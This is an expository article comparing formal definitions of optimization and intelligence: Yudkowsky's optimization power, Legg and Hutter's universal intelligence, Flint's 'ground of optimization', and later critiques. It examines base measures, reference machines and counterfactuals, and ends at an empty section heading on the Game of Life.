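# Yudkowsky's optimization power and its formal alternatives: Legg and Hutter, Flint, and the 2023 optimisation measures

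## Yudkowsky's measure and the three choices it leaves open

Optimization power (OP) measures, in bits, how far a process has steered the world toward outcomes that rank high in its preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed it in a series of blog posts in autumn 2008. A strong optimizer brings about an outcome so high in its ranking that few possible outcomes would rank as high or higher.

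Other researchers have tried to formalize the same notion. In 2007, before Yudkowsky's posts, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scored an agent across all computable environments. In 2020, Alex Flint described optimization as a tendency of a whole physical system. Two posts from 2023 compared an agent's action with a default distribution, the probabilities of outcomes if the agent were absent or did nothing. All of this work bears on three choices anyone must make before calculating Yudkowsky's measure: how to weight the possible outcomes, which outcomes to count as possible, and what the world would have been like without the optimizer.

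"Optimization" has a broader meaning here than in mathematics, where it usually means finding the minimum or maximum of a function. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) uses it for any case where a system's state improves over time by some criterion. This includes natural selection, though nobody wrote down its target, as well as a person, a chess program or a probe rolling to the bottom of a crater. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) adds that the label is useful when an observer can predict a process more easily from its goals than from its workings. For example, a spectator can be confident that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will win even if they can't predict its moves.

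### From a ranking to a number of bits

The definition needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better that does not record by how much one beats another. The other is a base measure, a weighting of the outcome space (the set of possible results) that tells how large or small any part of it is. With these in hand, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the outcome that the process achieved, collects every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divides the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. The logarithm turns the resulting share into bits:

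OP(x) = −log₂ [ μ{y : y ≽ x} / μ(Ω) ]

Here x is the achieved outcome, Ω the outcome space and μ the base measure, and y ≽ x means that y ranks at least as high as x. Each additional bit halves the share of Ω, measured by μ, that ranks at least as high as x. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. The shares are usually far smaller than that, and the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. For example, a Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla.

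In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through a small example. A system S faces eight equally likely states, which it ranks from worst to best. If it reaches the fifth state, it scores 1 bit, because four of the eight states are at least as good. The seventh state scores 2 bits, because two states are at least as good, and the best state scores 3, because only that state is. The worst scores 0, because all eight are at least as good. Even a state picked at random, however, scores about 1.1 bits on average. Altair finds this awkward and prefers to use the difference in score between an earlier and a later state, which is zero when nothing has changed.

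Bits add when goals are independent and "at least as good" means at least as good on both. If S hits a quarter of the space on one goal (2 bits) and an eighth on another (3 bits), it has hit one thirty-second of the joint space, which is 5 bits. The total can be lower if S instead judges outcomes by the sum of its two scores. For example, if each goal has eight states scored 1 to 8 and S reaches a 7 on one and an 8 on the other, three of the 64 possible pairs have a sum at least as high, which gives about 4.4 bits.

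Yudkowsky's measure leaves open where the preference ranking comes from. Thirty coin flips produce some string of heads and tails, and if we suppose that a mind wanted exactly that string, we would credit it with 30 bits of optimization. The economist Robin Hanson commented to Yudkowsky that, without a narrow prior over preferences, one can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that crediting a system with goals is worthwhile only if stating its goals and power shortens the description of what it goes on to do. The coins fail this test because a statement of the goal would be no shorter than a statement of the result.

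### The base measure

Yudkowsky gives two ways to measure the size of a target and does not choose between them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he writes that one can count the outcomes when the set is finite. He later describes OP as the improbability of the result relative to a prior for the unoptimized world, which makes the base measure a default distribution. The two methods agree in Armstrong's example only because he made the eight states equally likely. If the world, left alone, would end up in one of the two best states only one time in sixteen, the seventh state would score 4 bits instead of 2, although S would have done the same thing.

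In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky leans toward counting outcomes equally, taking simple random selection as his base case. But equal weighting still involves a choice, because the score depends on what gets equal weight. Snowflakes are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their molecules, so counting arrangements would give a cold cloud that makes one an enormous score. If the arrangements are instead weighted by their probability in ordinary winter weather, the score nearly vanishes. Counting also fails for continuous outcomes, as a commenter on the post pointed out, so the weights must then come from something else.

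Yudkowsky needs the default distribution for his further claim that a highly optimized event is strong evidence of an optimizer. Even then, the evidence is less direct than the number of bits suggests. Another commenter compared OP to the p-value, which likewise gives the probability of a result at least this extreme and omits how probable the actual result would be under the rival hypothesis. If every optimizer in the area is known to exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against the presence of one, even though chance alone would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

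Altair accepts that there is often no objective prior. To score a rocket that carries rock samples from a distant planet back to Earth, one could spread probability evenly over all the space containing both planets, over every outcome that releases as much energy as the fuel holds, or over every orbit with that energy that starts from the launch site. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival and the lower its score. Recent formal work still takes a starting distribution as given. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats "optimizing power" as a parameter that shifts probability from an initial distribution toward higher-valued states. When the parameter is zero, the initial distribution is unchanged.

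### The outcome space

Armstrong illustrates the second choice with an agent whose goal is to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs, and the agent scores about 33 bits for printing 0. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66 bits, though it prints the same 0 with no more thought. If the printer can handle any number of digits, the score is unbounded. The example draws on an objection from Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, that the metric was mostly a function of the size of the problem space and hardly deserved the name "power".

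The score can just as easily be too low. With two equally likely outcomes, no optimizer can score more than 1 bit. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It could vaporize the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, to power its search for any sign that it had been tricked, and it would still score about 1 bit. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which a single switch decides whether the world survives. Setting the switch correctly scores 1 bit, because OP measures how rare an outcome is and does not measure the stakes.

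A default distribution reduces the printer problem. If a printer with no agent attached would almost never produce an eleven-digit number, including such numbers among the possible outcomes barely changes the score. But the score then depends on which default distribution is chosen, and this remedy isn't available to someone who only counts outcomes.

### The counterfactual

Armstrong thought the most serious problem was the phrase "in the absence of optimization". The outcomes are final states of the world, and a final state includes whether S existed. The eight states he called equally likely are worlds without S, but the world S brings about contains S. To place that world among the eight, one has to say which of them it matches "apart from S". For most of the eight, the matching world is impossible, because S would have prevented it.

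He thought the missing piece was a coarse-graining, a rule for treating two worlds as the same when they differ only in ways one has decided to ignore. He had met the same problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post on how to build an AI that changes little. He wanted to compare the probabilities of future worlds with and without the AI, but nearly every fully described world has a probability close to zero in one case or the other. He tentatively proposed grouping worlds by a very long list of measurements, including the GDP of every country and the volume of sewage pumped through every city. He conceded that such a list might group together worlds that people would find very different, and that an AI might manipulate the measurements.

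The problem is somewhat smaller for OP than Armstrong makes it. The formula requires a ranking that covers worlds with and without S, and the probability that a world without S would rank as high as the actual one. It doesn't require pairing worlds one by one. Many preferences readily supply such a ranking because they concern only a few features of the world. A chess program's ranking, for example, depends on the result of the game.

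The score also depends on what "without S" means. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. If removing it leaves the heater off, the room might have one chance in 64 of being at 20 degrees, and the thermostat scores 6 bits. If the heater switches on and off at random instead, the chance might be one in four, and the thermostat scores 2 bits. Yudkowsky's definition gives no reason to prefer either comparison.

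### Uncertain outcomes

In all these cases the process reaches one definite outcome. Armstrong also tried to score a gamble. In the eight-state example, S has an even chance of reaching the best state (3 bits) or the fifth (1 bit). Yudkowsky had likened OP to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a mixture is the average entropy of its parts plus the uncertainty about which part one is in. Applied to OP, that rule gives the gamble 2 + 1 = 3 bits, as much as reaching the best state for certain, which cannot be right. A plain average gives 2 bits, the score of the seventh state. Yet if the best state's utility rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble is worth vastly more than the seventh state. If the seventh state's utility then rises to ten trillion minus one, the gamble is worth about half as much as that state. The average stays at 2 bits throughout, because OP depends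 only on the order of the states, which these changes leave the same.

Armstrong next tried including every possible gamble in the outcome space, with uniform weight. Getting the best state for certain is then a single point in a continuum of gambles, so it has measure zero and infinite OP. He concluded that OP has no simple rule for mixtures.

A commenter answered that Armstrong was mixing preferences with utilities, and that each could have its own measure. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and so also fixes choices between gambles. It is defined only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. A preference ordering doesn't contain this information, so a score built on one fails to track the value of a gamble. The commenter is right, but concedes Armstrong's main point that the 2008 formula covers only definite outcomes. Yudkowsky had said as much. To judge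 a plan with uncertain results, he wrote, one must know or infer a utility function and then ask what share of all possible plans has equal or greater expected utility. That works, but it requires a new space, consisting of plans, and a new base measure on it.

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* explains why Yudkowsky did not start from utilities. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 changes nothing about what an agent wants, so average utility cannot be used to compare agents with different goals. Without utilities, however, OP does not reflect the size of improvements. Armstrong complained in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which extends OP to actions by averaging it over their possible outcomes, states the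 same intuition that the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

### Power, effort and intelligence

Legg objected in the comments under *Optimization* that a target's relative size is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the slopes lead away from it. A commenter on the October post illustrated the point with two tasks, each requiring an output of ten million bits. Making all the bits the same scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two strings achieve it. Producing a pleasant song as an audio file scores lower, because far more strings achieve it, though it is plainly the harder task.

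Yudkowsky replied that OP measures neither effort nor impressiveness. He argued that the first task looks easy to people because they see the short program that solves it, but that someone who could only submit random strings to a tester would find it harder than the second. By the same reasoning, he would compare Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, and leave out its programmers, because they made one effort while the machine exerts optimization power in every game. He defined intelligence separately as efficient cross-domain optimization, which takes into account the resources used. He later admitted that his suggestion to divide OP by resources was "handwaving".

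Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had introduced the number as a way to quantify "the power of a mind", and very simple algorithms on modest hardware could earn huge scores. This objection is hard to answer if OP is meant to measure the power of a mind. It is weaker if OP records what a system brought about, which is how Armstrong read it. On that reading, an idiot king should have more OP than a brilliant peasant. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raised the same worry about a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. By that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

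Yudkowsky never expected anyone to calculate OP for most real problems. He called it a "gold standard", like exact Bayesian updating, that practical methods can only approximate. Bayesian updating also requires an initial choice, the prior, but evidence usually corrects a poor prior in time, whereas no number of observed successes will show which outcome space to use. When a reader asked in *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) whether anyone had made the concept precise, Armstrong pointed to his own criticisms of it. He called it a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if nobody took it too literally.

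## Legg and Hutter: scoring an agent across all computable environments

Universal intelligence is a score for how much reward an agent earns across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Legg and Hutter gave the full account in *Universal Intelligence* (December 2007), nine months before Yudkowsky set out OP, so their measure is a rival to his rather than a successor. It grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent described below. Legg and Hutter took informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, reduced them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

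### The definition

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. Formally, an agent π is a rule giving the probability of each action after any history, and an environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

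The next step is to turn a stream of rewards into one number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another averages 0.2 over 80 turns of exploration and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual way to compare them is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. But the rate is a free parameter, and any fixed rate makes the agent too short-sighted for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value in an environment is then its expected total reward:

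V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although there is a polynomial that fits all four numbers and continues with 58. They measure the simplicity of an environment by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum:

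Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments that keep reward within the cap. No program can calculate K in general, so Υ can only be approximated. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition rather than a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as a formal definition of machine intelligence and also notes that it can't be computed exactly.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works.

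| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.241 and agent B scores 0.216. B does better in two of the three environments, but A scores higher overall because its one success is in the simplest. A different reference machine could swap the complexities of the first two environments, so that the first takes 3 bits and the second takes 2. A's score would then drop to 0.141 while B's stayed at 0.216, so B would lead even though neither agent had changed its behaviour.

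Deep Blue would score very low, because it plays chess and fails at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, since that learner can exploit regularities in many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, which weights every computable environment that fits its history by simplicity and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. AIXI is not computable either. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank, because so much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from human senses.

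### The three choices

Unlike OP, which requires a weighting of outcomes, Υ requires a weighting of environments. Legg and Hutter supply that weighting, leaving only the reference machine to choose.

The size of the outcome space affects Υ much less than it affects OP. OP depends on how many outcomes rank at least as high as the one achieved, while Υ uses the reward itself. If an agent earns full reward for printing 0, giving it a printer with more digits doesn't change that reward. Its score can change only through the few bits needed to describe the new printer. Υ also reflects how much better one result is than another, which OP does not measure because it uses only their ranking.

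But the reward comes from the environment, whereas OP measures a process against that process's own preferences. An agent that ignored its rewards and pursued some fixed aim of its own with great success could have a high OP and a low Υ. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and give out rewards. For simplicity, they make it part of the environment. They don't put it inside the agent, because an agent in control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

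The measure doesn't require the third choice, what the world would have been like without the optimizer, because an environment specifies what follows every possible action. This relies on a clean boundary between agent and environment, which Flint rejects. However, the score includes reward the agent did nothing to bring about. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. If the toy case had a fourth environment that also did this but had a complexity of only 1 bit, both agents would gain 0.5. A would still lead, by 0.741 to 0.716, but its lead would shrink from about 12% to under 4%.

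Υ therefore has no natural zero. An outcome that any process would have matched scores 0 bits of OP, but even an agent that acts at random has a positive Υ. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, so every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### Dependence on the reference machine

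Any universal computer can simulate any other once it has a translation program. Changing the reference machine therefore changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of that program. A fixed difference matters little when measuring how far a long file can be compressed, but it can matter more in Υ, where complexity is an exponent and a change of c bits can multiply a weight by 2^c. In the toy case, changing the complexity of each of two environments by 1 bit was enough to reverse the order.

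Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change in this way, and suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well in a wide range of environments anyway. They also thought that natural choices of machine would not much change the order of their simple example agents, but they proved neither claim.

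Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how bad an unrestricted choice of reference machine can be. For any given environment, he constructed a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, which gives it a weight of one half. Every other environment needs a program that starts with a long string of zeros, so their combined weight is negligible. Each agent's score is then almost exactly half of what it earns in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue overtakes the table-keeping learner.

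Weighting environments equally can give every agent the same score. Hibbard also studied a finite version of the measure, in which environments are machines with a limited number of states, no state ever recurs, and all machines of the same size count equally. Every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards, because for each machine that gives a certain reward for an action in some state, another is identical except that it gives a different reward there. Since the state never recurs, the agent cannot benefit from having seen it. This result is related to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Some critics had cited that theorem against universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter had replied that it does not apply because their weights are unequal. Hibbard's result supports their reply,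 but it also means that a measure can distinguish between agents only by favouring some environments over others.

It is less clear whether the measure should favour simple environments. Hibbard argued that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, but the environments are programs that serve as questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. He preferred environments written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and given a minimum and a maximum length, so that they would resemble the physical world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also supports measuring performance across many environments and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

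Leike and Hutter found results that damage Hutter's own theory. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, they found a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also showed that AIXI can score close to zero if the examiner's reference machine differs from its own. The examiner can arrange this by working out AIXI's first action, then putting nearly all the weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.

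The proof for arbitrary policies uses what they call a dogmatic prior. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy and gives no further reward once it deviates. An AIXI with this prior keeps to the policy as long as it expects at least a modest reward from doing so, and so it never discovers that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the same example of how a bad prior can stop AIXI from learning to act optimally. Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A poor choice of machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors to a predictor's total.

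Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Any two agents that ever act differently therefore each beat the other in some environment. Hibbard's construction can reverse their ranking by giving half the weight to an environment where the lower-scoring agent does better. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in this branch of mathematics as proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. No ranking by Υ of two agents that ever act differently meets that standard.

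These reference machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith, but nobody has managed to define a natural one either. Leike and Hutter recount that the physicist Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they can simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists. Requiring short translation programs to and from a standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard machine. Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a weighted mixture of the priors from all universal machines is itself the prior of some single universal machine. The result concerns prediction, but it means we can't expect averaging to produce something more objective than the original priors. Υ may still order very different agents sensibly on any machine that people would actually use,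 but the order of agents as close as A and B depends on which machine is chosen by convention.

### One domain or many

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, efficient cross-domain optimization, is closer to Υ than OP is. OP scores one result in one domain, so Deep Blue can score highly in a single game. Υ covers "cross-domain" but omits "efficient". In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it uses far more time and material than human engineers. Legg and Hutter considered resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would give full credit even to an impossibly large table of precomputed answers. However, Υ does reward agents that learn from little experience.

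In the comments under *Optimization*, Legg objected that a target's relative size is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. When a reader suggested converting hard search spaces into easy ones before comparing them, Legg answered that one could sort all the outcomes by desirability and take the first, but the sorting would already have solved the problem. Yudkowsky replied that the order in which someone searches acts like a base measure. A person who has lost their keys looks first where the keys are most likely to be, and a solution seems obvious if the measure gives it a lot of weight. He wrote that one could use such a measure in place of equal weights, "but at that point you're bringing your own intelligence into the problem".

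Legg said that he had encountered these points in his own work on defining machine intelligence. He thought only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny that some tiny targets in huge spaces are trivial to find. Yudkowsky replied that what counts as trivial depends on how intelligent one already is. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, supported Legg with the example of finding the point nearest the origin in a space of any number of dimensions. Adding dimensions makes the target a smaller share of the space without making the task harder.

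This difference reflects a disagreement about whether the measure should assume that the world has simple structure. A smooth slope helps only an algorithm that relies on slopes leading to better solutions, and that reliance is unjustified if every possible problem is equally likely. Legg and Hutter build the assumption of simple structure into their weights, while Yudkowsky leaves it out of OP and reserves it for his separate notion of intelligence.

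Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has remarked that OP with a universal prior, which weights programs by their simplicity, is essentially the same as her own measure of goal-directed intelligence, provided that the utility function and the prior over environments are fixed and computing time is ignored. This version of OP ranks all the programs that could control the agent by their expected utility, instead of ranking outcomes, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n). OP is then minus the logarithm of the total weight of the programs that do at least as well as the agent. If the shortest of these has k bits, the total is at least 2^(−k), so OP is at most k, and it is close to k when the shortest programs make up most of the total weight. Kosoy's measure likewise depends on how long a program must be to do as well as the agent.

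This version of OP is consistent with Legg's view of easy targets. Producing ten million identical bits scored 9,999,999 bits when all strings had equal weight, but it scores almost nothing here because a very short program can do it. Kosoy added that a comparison across different goals should correct for the complexity of the utility function. A competent program usually has to contain a description of its goal, so fewer short programs can match an agent whose goal is complicated. That agent gets a higher score even if it is no more capable than an agent with a simple goal. The corrected score still depends on a reference machine, because the lengths of the programs and of the goal description both do.

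## Flint: optimization as a tendency of a whole physical system

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends toward a small set of arrangements from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. OP and universal intelligence both divide an agent from the world it acts on. Flint drops this division and asks how the agent and its surroundings behave together. He was inspired by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency, which describes the logical problems that arise when a theory treats an agent as separate from the physical world it belongs to.

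### The parts of the definition

The configuration space contains every physical arrangement a closed system could be in. The basin of attraction is the set of configurations from which the system evolves toward a target configuration set, which must be smaller than the basin. The system must also keep tending toward the same target set despite perturbations, which are changes made to it while it is running. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that this last condition is redundant, because a perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. Without that condition, Flint's optimizing system is what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor, and he acknowledges that the two concepts are very close.

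Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. Each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope, so the first step moves x from 1 to 1.004. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and later steps bring it back to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

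Even for a program of a few lines, one has to work out the basin. Flint describes it as including every number the variable can hold, but some starting guesses never reach √2. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, where the function is also zero. A guess of 0 stops the program immediately because the slope there is zero, and from a guess of 100 each step overshoots by more than the last.

Flint also counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set is the bottom. If someone pushes the ball as it rolls, it still ends up there. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The basin and the target stay the same, but the system can now cope with more kinds of perturbation. For example, if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it.

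Flint uses billiard balls in motion as an example of a system that is not optimizing. The balls eventually come to rest, but moving one a few inches while they are bouncing around would probably make them stop in a very different arrangement. The system has no small set of final arrangements that it tends to reach despite such changes.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three ways Flint proposes to describe an optimizing system. It is the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system without changing where it ends up, together with the size of the perturbations it can absorb. Flint says that the robot makes the ball's system more robust but also introduces weaknesses that the ball alone doesn't have. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Flint gives no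 rule for weighing the ability to overcome barriers against vulnerability to changes in memory, so his notion of robustness doesn't rank every pair of systems.

Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part that it optimizes. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but a tree is harder to divide this way. It grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, but no single part makes the rest grow. Its DNA doesn't fill this role, because every cell has a copy and the DNA depends on the rest of the tree for energy and materials.

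Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few of a robot's memory cells can make it put a vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a new place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objected to definitions that compare the world with what it would be like if the optimizer were missing or scrambled. One of his examples was a bottle cap. Suppose a bottle holds 100 molecules of water and, without the cap, each would independently have a one-in-two chance of still being inside. All 100 would then be inside with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a cap that keeps them there counts as having 100 bits of OP. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap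 because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because the basin and the target set are the same. Both consist of the configurations in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move into a smaller set. One reader replied that Flint had chosen this basin, and that it could just as well include configurations with water outside. An ordinary cap still fails the definition with this wider basin, because nothing brings escaped water back. The reader then imagined a cap that let molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, and the system would meet the definition. A real cap of this kind would need a power source, or it would break the second law of thermodynamics. Flint's definition handles both caps sensibly if one considers the widest possible basin.

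Filan's other example was his liver. He could not earn money without it, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be. The liver is complicated, so Yudkowsky can't dismiss it as easily as the cap. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

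This leaves the question mostly unanswered. Flint's notion of duality allows that some systems, such as the robot and the ball, have a part that does the optimizing, so it is reasonable to ask how to recognize that part. *Discovering Agents* (2022) calls his proposal insightful but observes that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment. The paper proposes testing whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A liver would presumably fail this test with respect to money, because it would work the same way if health stopped affecting income. Filan had also hoped for a definition based on a system's internal algorithm, so that one could check for optimization without running the system. Flint's definition doesn't allow this either, because it concerns only which states a system moves toward.

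### Perturbation in place of absence

The clearest advantage of Flint's definition over OP is that its counterfactuals concern a system that exists, so one can often test them by experiment. A thermostat's OP depends on what the heater would do without the thermostat. To apply Flint's definition, one warms or cools the room and watches whether the temperature returns to 20 degrees.

Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows the advantage with a hypothetical case in which he plays Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win. If Shin would win 95% of the time, a victory gives Filan less than 0.1 bits of OP, however carefully he plays. Filan thinks Flint's definition correctly treats him as optimizing to win, at least against a weaker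 opponent. Strictly, however, the definition applies to the whole system, including Shin, and does not determine how much of the credit is Filan's.

Flint's definition doesn't need a preference ordering, because the target is wherever the system tends to go. But a system can tend toward several things at once. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, since it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The reader who proposed the one-way cap pointed out that air drag will eventually bring a satellite down, so it does tend toward a target, which is wreckage on the Earth's surface. The billiard balls raise the same difficulty. If a configuration includes the balls' speeds as well as their positions, then "all the balls at rest" is a small target that they reach despite any number of nudges. Flint's verdicts on both systems depend on which target one chooses.

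Unlike a ranking, a target set also doesn't allow for degrees of success. This limitation comes up in Flint's example of a person earning money, whose bank balance has no upper limit. He describes the target there as a continuous gradient, which is closer to a ranking than to a set.

Another commenter objected that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program can minimize a function by differentiating it and solving for the point where the slope is zero, without improving a guess step by step. The computer's initial state can be treated as the starting configuration, but the program has no equivalent of the variable that someone could safely overwrite in the square-root example. It solves the same kind of problem but has much less of the robustness that Flint takes as the sign of optimization.

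### The size of the target set

Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, so it needs a measure on configurations. Flint doesn't supply one, and his essay gives no single number comparable to OP. He does compare the sizes of the two sets when he considers the universe as a whole, which tends toward maximum entropy. Nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set fills almost the entire basin, and he concludes that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

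Physics complicates the choice of measure. At the microscopic level, a closed system obeys reversible laws, under which two different exact states never evolve into the same one. A set of exact states therefore keeps its size as it evolves and cannot fit into a smaller set. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, friction warms the ground, and each starting position leaves a slightly different pattern of heat. The target set is smaller than the basin only if we consider the ball's position and ignore the heat. Flint allows for this when he writes of the configuration of "some part of the universe", but someone still has to choose the part. Armstrong had found that OP needs a similar rule about which differences to ignore.

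In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C and Ebtekar (2025) start from this constraint and distinguish three ways an agent can reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the entropy of the whole. One is to release waste heat into the environment.

Infinite spaces cause a different problem. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of an algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends close to a square root. The small interval around the answer contains as many real numbers as the whole positive line, so the target is no smaller than the starting set when measured by counting points. The interval is smaller by length, but the positive line is infinitely long, so every such interval would be infinitely small by comparison.

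Even in a finite space, the size of the basin depends on how one describes the system. A commenter on Flint's essay noted that one can add any number of dummy dimensions that the system resets to zero at every step. To see the effect, suppose we score a system by the logarithm of the ratio between basin and target. This score is an illustration and is not Flint's. If the basin has 2²⁰ configurations and the target set has 2⁵, the score is

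log₂(2²⁰ / 2⁵) = 15 bits.

Adding ten binary variables that always reset to zero enlarges the basin to 2³⁰ configurations but leaves the target set at 2⁵. The score rises from 15 to 25 bits, although the system does nothing new that anyone cares about. If the ten variables kept their values instead, both sets would grow by the same factor and the score would stay at 15 bits.

The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the configuration space, which would rule out dummy variables because they lengthen the description for no benefit. But the result would still depend on a prior over what counts as simple. The commenter wanted any disagreement to be bounded, as it is for Kolmogorov complexity when the reference machine changes, but suspected this might be impossible.

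Simplicity doesn't help when the extra dimensions are real. A program that repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to zero would score 8 bits, and one that does the same to a 64-bit variable would score 64 bits, although the task is no harder. This is the same as Armstrong's printer problem, and Flint's definition has no default distribution to reduce it.

### The definition applied to the Game of Life

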